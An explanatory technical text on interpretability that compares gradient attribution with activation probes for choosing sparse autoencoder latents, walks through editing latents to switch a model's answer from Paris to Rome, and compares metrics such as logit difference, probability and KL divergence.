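Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, no activation statistic can make gradients unnecessary. For example, suppose two latents always have the same value, and the logit for Paris rises with that value. The later layers might use only the first latent, only the second, or some of each, and the observations would look the same. If they use only the second, removing the first has no effect on the logit, even though it correlates perfectly with the answer.

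The proof generalises this. Take the activations from a set of prompts and consider the space spanned by the differences between them. Let F(x) be the model's output for an activation x, let x₁ be one of the observed activations, and let v be any vector at right angles to that space. Now define a second possible output function:

G(x) = F(x) + v · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so F and G give the same outputs on all the prompts, as well as the same correlations, probes and rankings. But if an edit adds a vector u that points partly outside the space, its effects under F and G differ by v · u. One can choose v to make that difference any size, positive or negative, so the observed activations and outputs don't determine even the sign of the edit's effect.

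How much this matters depends on how much of an edit lies outside the space the differences span. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the differences spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. With enough varied prompts, the differences could span every dimension, and the proof would no longer apply. But a statistic that considers one latent at a time could still fail in the way the two matching latents illustrate. Gradients avoid the problem because they come from the model's weights, which determine how it responds to activations that no prompt has produced.

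### Comparing predictions with measured effects

Guo and colleagues then tested both kinds of evidence on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks covered facts such as capitals and national languages, as well as antonyms, copying and arithmetic. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. The output was the log-probability of the right answer.

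Their probe was a linear regression that predicted this output from how strongly a latent's direction was present in the activation at the final position. An edit's predicted effect is the regression's slope times the change in that strength. For small steering edits, the probe's slopes were too large by a median factor of over 100 in every model, while attributions were almost exactly right. For all 380 latents tested, attribution had the correct sign and was closer than the probe to the measured effect.

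Guo and colleagues also ablated single latents and compared the predicted direction of the change with the measured one. Gradient predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model, and probe predictions in 17% to 35%. The probe results were worse than chance partly because of the scoring. The probe used only the final position, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there, and they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem, but their signs still differed from attribution's for 16% to 54% of latents.

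The gradient predictions were less reliable about the size of the change. Their correlation with the measured effects was above 0.94 on GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 on the two Gemma models. The probe's correlations were lower on all four models.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a statistical method that measures the importance of latents while allowing for dependence between them, selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the activation four times as much as ablating the 23rd, but it raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. In standard deviations of the log-probability, the gradient predicted effects of 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201.

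Guo and colleagues call this example post hoc. They wrote the rule for choosing it after seeing the overall results. The rule required a task on which attribution had done better than FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. On the two other prompts they show, ablating the same 23rd-ranked latent raised the right answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007. No ablation in the example changed the model's top answer, so the example illustrates only a difference in effect size.

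A broader comparison used sets of up to ten latents and measured the effect of ablating each set on prompts not used to select it. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was not statistically clear, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because it scores sets by the size of their effect on the answer, and attribution selects latents for a large effect. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger effect is not necessarily a better edit.

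### Detection and intervention

Researchers had noticed before Guo and colleagues' paper that the features that best predict a model's behaviour often differ from those that best change it. Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2024 term for this, the "predict/control discrepancy". The broadest recent comparison is *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), which covers 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Its methods use contrasting examples, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence, to build a single direction for a concept from either activations or gradients.

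Directions built from activations were best at detecting the concept, while those built from gradients were best at changing the output. When both were averaged over the contrasting examples and applied to activations, the gradient directions had about twice the effect. This advantage largely disappeared when Drechsel and Herbold used all layers together instead of only the best one.

In Drechsel and Herbold's comparison, SAE latents had the lowest average intervention score, 0.050, which corresponds to moving the target's probability by about five percentage points. But they had picked each latent for how well it detected the concept, so the result is weak evidence about latents picked by attribution. When they chose latents from activations before the target word, where an intervention has to act, the score rose to 0.075. This was still far below the scores of their gradient methods, which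 construct new directions instead of selecting SAE latents.

A latent's effect can also change from one prompt to another. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same latent on many prompts and compared the resulting changes in all the logits. Among the latents that the country masks had selected and that had enough usable prompts, only 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the top-k SAE, and 6 of 1,750 in the third SAE consistently changed the logits in a single direction. Another 14% to 36% had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and most of the rest had no clear pattern.

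This requirement is stricter than the one for the Rome edit, which only has to lower "Paris" relative to "Rome". Ablating a Paris latent might do that on two prompts even if it raises "London" on one and "Berlin" on the other. But it may not work on every wording, so an experimenter who wants an edit that works on paraphrases should average the attributions over several wordings.

### Where gradients fail

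Attribution assumes that the slope at the original activation stays constant, so its estimates get worse as the edit grows. Guo and colleagues shifted each latent by the largest value it took on their test prompts. For 4% to 24% of the latents that FDFI had selected, depending on the model, the estimate was off by more than half its own size. With shifts five times as large, this share was 65% to 74%. For small edits, attribution identified the latent with the largest effect per unit of shift in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 when the shift equaled the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times that, where random choice would succeed in about 3.

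An advantage of interchange interventions is that they usually move each latent by no more than its normal maximum, but copying many latents at once still makes a large edit. In the Turkish example, the attributions of the ten latents in the attribution set predicted a total change of 0.479, but the measured change was 0.381.

Saturation causes a different error. When an output has levelled off, as probabilities do near 0 and 1, its gradient is close to zero even though a larger edit would change it. In the running example, Paris has a probability of 0.973, so a small change in its logit changes its probability by only about 0.026 times as much (0.973 × 0.027). Taking the gradient of the logit difference avoids this, but attention inside the model also uses a softmax and can saturate. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes attribution on SAE latents as generally quite good, though it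 tends to underestimate some effects. A variant based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the old and new activations, was significantly more accurate but takes extra forward and backward passes.

Scoring latents by the effect of ablating them misses those that are inactive on the prompt. The Rome latent has a value of zero on the Eiffel Tower prompt, so ablating it changes nothing and its attribution is zero, however strongly its direction favours Rome. Using the latent's value from the source run, as in the table above, solves this. A latent that is inactive in both runs still scores zero, and the experimenter can find it only with other source prompts or one of the other methods.

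Gradients can also mispredict how an edit will change the latents at the next layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied top-k SAEs on small Pythia models. Ablating one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The usual prediction misses these changes because it assumes that the same latents stay active. Adding the predicted changes to every latent's score and reapplying the top-k rule cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 on one pair of SAEs. But when Li put the corrected latents back into the model, they gave a worse prediction of its output on a grammar task. The attribution for the Rome edit avoids this problem because it doesn't pass through a second SAE.

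Attribution is therefore best for making a shortlist. The experimenter can average it over several base and source prompts, take the ten or twenty latents with the most negative scores, and actually edit them, first one at a time and then in combination. Testing combinations matters because two latents may have the same effect, in which case copying only one would leave the answer at Paris but copying both would change it.

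## Changing latents and returning the result to the model

Once the experimenter has chosen a layer, a token position and some latents, the edit itself takes only a few lines of code. Most of it is in a hook, a function that receives an activation while the model is running and can hand back a different one. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the base prompt up to the chosen layer.
2. Take the activation x at the chosen position and encode it to get the latents z.
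3. Change the chosen latents and leave the rest alone. Call the result z′.
4. Decode z′.
5. Use the result to build a new activation x′, and write it back in place of x.
6. Run the remaining layers from x′ and read off the logits.

Steps 3 and 5 can each be done in several ways, and the method used at step 5 can change the model's answer even if the experimenter does nothing at step 3.

### Replacing the activation or adding the change

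Let D(z) be the decoder's whole output, including its constant vector. The simplest way to build the new activation is to use what the decoder produces:

x′ = D(z′)

The alternative is to keep the original activation and add only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + D(z′) − D(z)

The reconstruction error is e = x − D(z), so the second formula is the same as D(z′) + e. Jørgensen and Hansen compute it in this form. They save the error, change a latent, decode, and add the error back.

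If the experimenter changes no latents, z′ equals z. The second formula then returns x exactly, and the model behaves normally. The first formula returns x − e, so the later layers lose any information in e that they were using to produce "Paris".

Full replacement can make a weak edit look successful. In an invented example where the two effects add, suppose that swapping in the unedited reconstruction lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1.5, and that editing the latents lowers it by another 2. Full replacement then gives −0.5, so the model answers "Rome". Adding only the decoded change gives 2, so the model still answers "Paris". More than half of the apparent effect came from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Anyone who uses full replacement should therefore also run the model on the unedited reconstruction and use that result as the baseline for measuring the edit. With some public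 SAEs, the model loses much of its knowledge about cities when the unedited reconstruction is swapped in.

With a linear decoder, the constant vectors cancel and the second formula becomes

x′ = x + sum over edited latents of (new value − old value) × decoder direction

so there is no need to decode anything. Cunningham and colleagues used this version for interchange interventions in 2023, on sentences in which the model has to complete a name.

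Keeping the error also has a drawback, since it comes from the base run and may contain information about Paris that no latent captures. Even if the experimenter copies every latent from the Colosseum prompt, the result is the Colosseum activation with the Eiffel Tower's error in place of its own. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar limit with their sparser autoencoders, which reconstructed activations less accurately and whose latents, when patched, could not bring the model's output as close to the target. Copying the error along with all the latents would remove the limit, but that is the same as ordinary activation patching.

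Encoding x′ again is also a useful check, because the encoder may not return z′. Decoder directions overlap, and the error term can itself activate latents. If the "Rome" latent was set to 3 but comes back as 1, the later layers receive a slightly different activation from the one the experimenter intended.

### Five ways to change a latent

| Operation | New value of the latent | Use |
|---|---|---|
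| Set to zero | 0 | Test whether the answer depends on the latent, or remove the old answer |
| Set to a mean | Its average over a set of reference prompts | Remove what is particular to this prompt |
| Clamp | A fixed value v | Hold a concept at the same level on every prompt |
| Add a multiple of the decoder direction | Old value + a | Push the output towards a concept |
| Interchange | Its value in the source run | Insert what the model computed for another prompt |

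Setting a latent to zero subtracts its whole contribution from the activation, which can remove an answer without determining what replaces it. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) set a group of China-related latents to zero while Gemma-2-2B was completing a sentence about China's capital. Before the edit, "Beijing" had a probability of 97%. Afterward, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so the model still favored capitals, but no longer that of a particular country. An edit meant to produce "Rome" must add something to the activation as well as subtract from it.

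For most SAE latents, setting the latent to its mean is nearly the same as setting it to zero. A latent that has the value 5 on one token in a hundred, and is otherwise inactive, has a mean of 0.05. The difference matters more if the average covers only similar prompts. Across a hundred prompts of the form "… is in the city of", a latent for "a city name comes next" would have a high mean. Setting it to that mean would keep the answer a city name, while setting it to zero could stop the model from naming a city.

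Clamping sets a latent to a number the experimenter picks, and adding increases it by that number, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an "Italy" latent is at 0 on one prompt and at 3 on another. Clamping it to 5 raises it by 5 on the first prompt and by 2 on the second. Adding 5 brings it to 5 on the first and 8 on the second. Adding doesn't require the encoder, since the new activation is x + a × d, where x is the original activation, a is the amount added and d is the latent's decoder direction. But it can push a latent that is already active well beyond its usual range. In the AxBench experiments on Gemma models, adding worked better than clamping. Clamping has worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, so it makes sense to try both.

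A clamp can also set a latent to a value that the encoder would never produce. A ReLU encoder never outputs negative values, for example, but some methods for making a model forget a subject clamp latents below zero.

Interchange is the only operation in the table that takes a latent's new value from a particular run on another prompt. This keeps each latent within a range that real text produces. But some values come from the Colosseum prompt and the rest from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and perhaps no ordinary sentence activates both sets of latents together.

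### A worked example with two latents

Suppose a "France" latent has the value 3 and an "Italy" latent has the value 0. Each unit of France adds 1 to the Paris logit, and each unit of Italy adds 1 to the Rome logit. These numbers are invented, as are the starting logits of 6 and 2. The experimenter sets France to 0 and Italy to 2.

| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris logit | 6 | −3 | 3 |
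| Rome logit | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| Logit difference | 4 | −5 | −1 |

Rome is now ahead. Neither change would have been enough alone, since removing France leaves a difference of 1 and adding Italy leaves a difference of 2. With the France latent at 3, the Italy latent would have to exceed 4 to put Rome ahead, but with France at 0 it only has to exceed 1.

This sum leaves out normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If the edit makes that vector 25% larger, every logit is 0.8 times the value in the table, so Paris gets 2.4, Rome gets 3.2, and the difference is −0.8. This rescaling alone can't put Paris back in front, because it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. But the model also normalises the inputs to each later layer, where the change in scale affects nonlinear calculations.

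The table's calculation also leaves out the later layers, which is a larger omission. An attention head several layers up might use the France direction to add more evidence for Paris, or another might add the same evidence from the word "Eiffel", which the edit hasn't changed. The effect per unit can vary as the latent changes, and changing two latents together may do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The calculation is exact only after the last layer and before the final normalisation. Anywhere else it is an estimate, and the experimenter has to run the model to measure the actual effect.

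### Token positions and strength

Jørgensen and Hansen clamp their latent on every token, including the start-of-text marker. This suits their goal of getting a topic such as baseball into whatever the model writes, but it is too imprecise for changing one fact. An edit that turns on "Italy" at every word of the Eiffel Tower prompt would also turn it on at every word of a question about the Louvre, and would probably worsen the answers to the control questions. Cunningham and colleagues also edit every position, but they use an interchange, which changes activations only at words where the two runs have different latent values.

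Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *SCAN* on whether to edit a single fact at the subject's last token or at the final position. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the input. For 1,000 CounterFact facts on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, they used attribution to select the latents behind the original answer. About half of these latents were at the final position, and over 75% were at either the final position or the subject's last token.

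The latents at the final position were often about the question in general. For a prompt about someone's mother tongue, one latent promoted "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic", and it was also active on a similar prompt about a different person. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of latents they shared by the number selected for either. On Qwen3-8B, using all the selected latents, the average overlap was 0.258 between an edited prompt and its paraphrase and 0.297 between an edited prompt and one about another subject. When they used only latents active at the subject's last token, the averages were 0.594 and 0.162. An edit that should carry over to paraphrases without affecting the Louvre is therefore more likely to work at "Tower", the subject's last token, than at "of", the final position, provided the layer is early enough that the model still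 uses the subject's position.

If the model generates more than one token, the experimenter also has to decide whether the hook should edit the new tokens as well. Even if it doesn't, the original edit normally still affects them. This is because models normally store the attention data for earlier tokens, and in the layers above the edit that data comes from the altered activations. If the software instead recomputes the whole text for each new token, the hook has to reapply the edit each time.

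An interchange doesn't require choosing an edit strength, because the source run supplies the values. For clamping and adding, the usual approach is to try a range of strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 20 clamping values from 100 to 575 for each latent, with 20 responses at each value. They used some of the responses to choose the best value, scored it on the rest, and repeated this over many splits. They chose a separate value for each latent because they didn't expect one value to suit them all, whereas AxBench had used the same value for every latent.

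For a factual edit, a sensible strength is the smallest one that makes the model answer "Rome" on most of a set of prompts outside the test set, since anything stronger risks extra damage for no benefit. It also helps to compare the length of the added vector with that of the original activation. If the added vector is several times longer, the later layers are mostly responding to the edit, and a change of answer is weak evidence of how the model normally answers questions about the tower.

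### Editing through a standard autoencoder

Everything said so far about decoder directions depends on the decoder being linear. A standard autoencoder often has a decoder with at least one nonlinear layer in it, such as

D(z) = W₂ φ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and φ is a function like ReLU. A latent of this decoder has no fixed direction. Suppose that one unit inside it computes max(0, z₁ − z₂). Raising z₁ from 0 to 2 increases the unit's output by 2 if z₂ is 0, and does nothing at all if z₂ is 2. The same change to the same latent can therefore have different effects on the Eiffel Tower prompt and on its paraphrase.

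The six steps still work, but the experimenter has to decode both the old and the new latents in full and add the difference, as in x + D(z′) − D(z). Adding the difference is usually the better version here, because a small code can leave a large reconstruction error. The experimenter can no longer calculate the change in the activation from one latent alone. Attribution has to use the decoder's slope at the current latents instead of a fixed d, and the slope is accurate only near that point.

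Choosing which latents to change is also harder, because the latents of a dense code may not represent anything in particular. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, we can mix the latents with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the decoder without changing any reconstruction. We therefore have no reason to expect a "France" latent in such a code. An experimenter could copy the entire code from the source run, or look for a direction in the code that separates Paris from Rome, but it isn't obvious what advantage using the autoencoder this way has over working with the activation directly.

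Chaudhary and Geiger, like Deng and colleagues, made their factual edits through sparse autoencoders, so their results don't show how well a standard one would do. Cunningham and colleagues compared sparse and non-sparse codes, but on names instead of facts. They edited Pythia-410M's activations at layer 11 as it processed a sentence, so that it would predict a different name. To get equally close to the target output, they needed fewer patches and smaller edits with sparse latents than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. An autoencoder they trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage. But it had a linear decoder and no bottleneck, so the result is only indirect evidence about standard autoencoders with small codes.

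### Making a model answer about a different country

Deng and colleagues ran the published experiment closest to the two-latent calculation above, but changed groups of latents instead of single ones. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, all of which it answers correctly, and tried to make it answer for a different country, a different relation, or both.

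They first ran prompts with three solved examples (such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima") and encoded the activations at every layer with SAEs of 16,384 latents. At each token they kept the five most active latents per layer. They then linked latents in neighbouring layers whose values had a correlation above 0.9 over the prompt, and dropped any latent that is active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. This left several connected groups for each prompt. They ablated each group to see how much the output changed, and picked by hand the groups that seemed to represent the country and the relation. The final group for China contains only the latents that appeared for all three relations.

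The test prompts used a different wording and included no solved examples. To turn a question about China into one about Nigeria, the edit set the China group of latents to zero and raised each latent in the Nigeria group by a fixed fraction of its highest observed value. The edit succeeded if the model then gave the answer for Nigeria. A comparison test edited only the most influential latent for each country and relation.

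| What they changed | Success with groups | Success with single latents |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Single latents did surprisingly well, but the groups did better by 10 to 15 percentage points. Some successful edits had weak results. Switching a question about China's language to its currency made "Yuan" the top answer, but with a probability of only 12%. The method was also less reliable outside geography. For translating words, the success rates were 75% for changing the word, 98% for changing the target language and 64% for changing both. The corresponding rates for transforming verbs (into the past tense, for example) were 48%, 23% and 19%.

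Deng and colleagues replaced activations with the decoder's output, so they didn't keep the reconstruction error. Losing that error is unlikely to explain the main result. A bad reconstruction might stop the model from answering "Beijing", but it probably wouldn't make the model answer with the capital of whichever country the experimenters had chosen. Accuracy on other country questions also stayed at 100% after they ablated a group. However, they ran that test only with ablation, so it would miss any side effects of turning up the Nigeria group.

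The choice of strength is a greater concern. According to an earlier version of the paper, the fractions were 0.1 for countries and 0.45 for relations, which gave the highest success rates. If the reported rates come from the same questions used to choose the fractions, they are somewhat too high. That version also reports similar results for the larger Gemma-2-9B, with success rates of 93% for countries, 97% for relations and 92% for both.

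For the Eiffel Tower, the most important limitation is that the edit changes the whole subject, not just one fact about it. Swapping the China group for the Nigeria group makes the model answer as if the question had been about Nigeria, so the capital, currency and language all change together. The equivalent edit would make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as the Colosseum, so it would say "Rome" but might also say that the tower is made of stone. The study shows that latents can control which country and which relation a model answers about, but not that they can change China's capital without also changing its currency.

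### Edits that last

These edits last only while the hook is in place, so they can't permanently correct an outdated fact. Three recent methods use sparse codes to make lasting edits, but only one changes the original model's weights.

*MicroEdit* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) freezes the language model and the SAE's encoder, and trains the SAE's decoder. For each new fact, gradient descent adjusts the decoder directions of the latents that are active on the prompt (192 per token for Llama-3-8B) until the model gives the new answer. Unlike the edits described so far, this changes the latents' directions and keeps their values fixed. The SAE has to stay attached to the model permanently, here at layer 30.

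A permanently attached SAE would add reconstruction error to the model's activations on every prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore add a switch that measures the distance between the original activation and the SAE's output. If the distance is below a threshold, the model continues from the SAE's output, and otherwise from the original activation. Training keeps this distance small for edited facts so that the model uses the SAE's output for them. After 1,000 edits with questions from zsRE, the model gave the new answer on 87% of the edited questions and 65% of their paraphrases. Its score on unrelated questions was 1.00 with the switch and 0.67 without it. They attribute the drop to imperfect reconstruction, but the 1,000 edits had also changed the decoder, and this test can't separate the two causes.

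Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding only a difference. They train new decoder directions for the chosen transcoder latents, store them, and leave the language model as it was. When a later prompt activates a similar enough set of latents, the system adds

sum over edited latents of latent value × (new direction − old direction)

to the model's activation. On any other prompt it adds nothing. After 1,000 CounterFact edits on Gemma-2-2B, it scored 100% on the edited prompts, 89% on paraphrases and 92% on prompts about other subjects. The price is that the system has to work out which latents matter for each new prompt before it can decide whether to step in. Like MicroEdit, it is really an interception that never gets switched off, and a copy of the language model without the extra parts would still have the old facts.

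Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, does change the model's own weights, but the models are image classifiers. He trains an SAE on the activations just before the final layer, picks a latent that is strongly associated with one class, and rescales the final layer's weights:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 ± α|dⱼ|)

Here dⱼ is the j-th entry of the latent's decoder direction, and the weight connects the j-th entry of the activation to a class score. α sets the strength of the edit, with a plus sign to strengthen the latent's influence and a minus sign to weaken it. Weakening a "church" latent cut a classifier's accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other classes. Steering the activations with the same SAE worked about as well, so the main advantage of editing the weights is that the model then runs without a hook or an SAE.

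The matching weights in a language model would be the unembedding matrix, which the model uses for every token of every prompt. Rescaling it could make "Paris" less likely everywhere, in prompts about the Louvre as well as those about the Eiffel Tower. A hook can limit the change to prompts about one of them by acting only when the relevant latents are active.

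## Measuring the change with logit differences and probabilities

The experimenter now has two lists of logits, one from the base run and one from the edited run, and wants a number for how far the edit moved the model's answer from Paris to Rome. There are many ways to calculate this number, and the choice can change which latents appear to matter and even which token position appears best to edit.

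The two-latent edit from the previous section set "France" to 0 and "Italy" to 2. If the invented logits for London and "other" stay the same, this edit gives the following probabilities.

| Next token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 3 | 0.973 | 0.256 |
| Rome | 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.696 |
| London | 1 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| other | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

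### The logit difference as a ratio of probabilities

Let S be the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same S, so in the ratio of two probabilities S cancels:

P(Paris) / P(Rome) = [exp(Paris logit) / S] / [exp(Rome logit) / S] = exp(Paris logit − Rome logit)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

log P(Paris) − log P(Rome) = Paris logit − Rome logit

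The logit difference is therefore the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. In the edited run, this ratio is 0.256 / 0.696 = 0.368, and its log is −1. An experimenter who can see only a model's log-probabilities can get the logit difference by subtracting one answer's log-probability from the other's.

The logit difference stays the same when an edit adds the same amount to every logit, or to only the two answers' logits. For example, a latent that means "a city name comes next" might raise the logits of Paris and Rome by 2 each, which makes both more probable without changing the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this one of the main advantages of the logit difference. The disadvantage is that the formula also leaves out the other 49,998 tokens.

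### The link to the residual stream

A token's logit is the dot product of its own vector in the unembedding matrix with the normalised final activation. Subtracting two logits therefore means subtracting two of these vectors:

logit difference = (u_Paris − u_Rome) · N(x)

Here x is the residual-stream vector at the last position after the last layer, and N is the final normalisation. Without N, the logit difference would be a linear function of x. Each vector that a layer added to the residual stream would contribute its dot product with u_Paris − u_Rome, and these contributions would add up to the logit difference.

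Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the usual formula for N:

N(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

The numbers μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, while γ and β are learned vectors, with γ multiplying entry by entry. (Many newer models use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean.) One can fold everything except the division by σ into the unembedding vectors, which leaves

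logit difference = w · x / σ + constant

where w is the adjusted version of u_Paris − u_Rome. The direction that favours Paris over Rome is thus the same for every prompt, but the number of logits that a step along it buys depends on σ, and σ depends on x.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, treat the normalisation as roughly linear because σ varies little between prompts in a trained model. Baroni and colleagues measured the error from this approximation. They removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and compared the true change in the correct token's logit with the change predicted by holding σ fixed. The average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained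 to work without the division, as expected from the algebra.

Both claims can be true. If removing a head changes σ by only 1%, a logit of 15 moves by about 0.15, which may be as much as the head itself contributed. A logit difference of 4 would move by only 0.04, so the shortcut is probably safer for differences than for the single logits that Baroni and colleagues studied. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) also reported a milder problem. Its direct readings of neurons' contributions differed from the patched effects in magnitude but showed the same overall pattern.

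None of this affects a logit difference measured by running the edited model to the end, because the model applies its own normalisation. The error arises only when the experimenter predicts the difference from the residual stream, for instance when ranking latents near the last layer by how far their decoder directions point along w.

### Formulas for the size of an edit

Three scores use the logit difference. The first is the raw change:

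raw change = base − edited = 4 − (−1) = 5

A positive score means the edit moved the logit difference towards Rome. The score is in logits, so it is easy to compare between edits to one prompt but harder to compare between models, whose logits can differ in scale.

The second divides by the distance between the base run and the source run. If the unedited model's logit difference on the Colosseum prompt is −4 (again invented), then

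normalised effect = (base − edited) / (base − source) = 5 / 8 = 0.625

A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the model as far towards Rome as the Colosseum prompt does. Zhang and Nanda always normalise in this way. Some papers subtract the original answer's logit from the new one's instead, but this changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so the score is the same. The score at which the answer changes depends on the logit differences of the original and source runs. Here the two cities tie at 4/8, or 0.5, but if the source run had a logit difference of −1, they would tie at 0.8.

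Makelov and colleagues use a third score, the fractional logit difference decrease, which needs no source run:

fractional decrease = (base − edited) / base = 5 / 4 = 125%

At 100%, the two answers have equal logits, and above 100% the new answer has the higher logit. This measure suits edits that clamp a latent or add a multiple of its direction, because there may be no source prompt to compare with.

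The measures based on probability are these:

probability shift = P(Rome) after − P(Rome) before

log-odds of Rome = log [P(Rome) / (1 − P(Rome))]

KL divergence = sum over tokens of P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

In the last formula P and Q are two complete probability distributions, such as those of the base run and the edited run. The divergence is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. The values for the example are:

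| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −1 | −5 |
| P(Paris) | 0.973 | 0.256 | −0.72 |
| P(Rome) | 0.018 | 0.696 | +0.68 |
| P(Paris) − P(Rome) | 0.955 | −0.440 | −1.40 |
| Log-probability of Paris | −0.03 | −1.36 | −1.33 |
| Log-probability of Rome | −4.03 | −0.36 | +3.67 |
| Log-odds of Rome | −4.01 | 0.83 | +4.84 |
| Top answer | Paris | Rome | changed |

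The edit lowered Paris's logit by 3 and raised Rome's by only 2, but the two log-probabilities suggest that it mainly promoted Rome. Lowering Paris shrank S from 415 to 78, which added 1.67 to every token's log-probability. Rome's log-odds also rose by more than 2, because the total weight of the other tokens fell. Only the logits show which answer moved, and they are reliable only if the edit hasn't shifted the whole vocabulary's logits up or down.

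The KL divergence from the base run to the edited run is 1.22, and in the opposite order it is 2.29, so a paper has to give the order. Zhang and Nanda use KL to measure how much closer a patch brings the output to that of the source run. If the source run's logits are Paris 2, Rome 6, London 1 and other 0, the divergence from the source run falls from 3.82 before the edit to 0.26 after it. The edit therefore covers 93% of the distance to the source run by KL, but 62.5% by logit difference. The percentages differ because Rome already has most of the probability at a logit difference of −1, so going on to −4 changes the distribution relatively little.

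A low KL divergence also doesn't show that an edit left the logits unchanged. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a construction in which the divergence tends to zero while a log-probability changes without limit. For example, if a token's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million and one other token has the rest of the probability, the first token's log-probability drops by 6.9 but the divergence is only about 0.006. The paper proves a bound that applies when no token's probability is too small. But in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some token must have a probability of 0.00002 or less, and at that level the bound allows the squared differences to add up to 23 million times the divergence.

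The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the edit changes the answer. It can be defined in at least three ways. The first counts prompts on which Rome overtakes Paris, the second requires Rome to be the top token in the whole vocabulary, and the third and loosest counts any change of top token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the third, under the name "first token change rate". That version suits a test of whether a patch changes the output at all, but it is too loose for the Rome edit because it would also count a change to London.

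### How probabilities mislead

The next table keeps Paris at 6, London at 1 and "other" at 0, and raises Rome by 2 logits at a time.

| Rome logit | Logit difference | P(Rome) | Gain from the last 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.002 | |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 2 | 0.118 | 10.0 points |
| 6 | 0 | 0.498 | 37.9 points |
| 8 | −2 | 0.880 | 38.2 points |
| 10 | −4 | 0.982 | 10.2 points |
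| 12 | −6 | 0.998 | 1.6 points |

The same change in logit difference can change the probability by 1.5 percentage points or by 38, depending only on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, in which an increase of 2 logits adds either 1 or 40 percentage points. They argue that logits are closer to how a transformer works, because a layer can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but cannot easily add a fixed amount to the probability.

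This matters when the experimenter wants to know how much each latent contributes. In the worked example, zeroing the France latent alone changes the logit difference by 3, setting the Italy latent to 2 alone changes it by 2, and doing both changes it by 5, so the effects add without interacting. The same edits raise P(Rome) by 22, 10 and 68 percentage points, which could wrongly suggest that the two latents amplify each other.

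Heimersheim and Nanda also plot several metrics for a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The right answer's rank jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17 and levels off after layer 18, but the logit difference rises only modestly around layer 17. From the probability curve alone, a reader could easily conclude that layer 17 is decisive.

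Probabilities are least informative near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point, and the log-probability by only 0.01. But if the other logits stay fixed, the token's own logit has to rise by 9.22, which takes a large change inside the model. Under the same condition, a fall from 1% to 0.0001% requires the logit to drop by 9.22. The log-probability falls by about as much, but the probability still changes by less than one percentage point.

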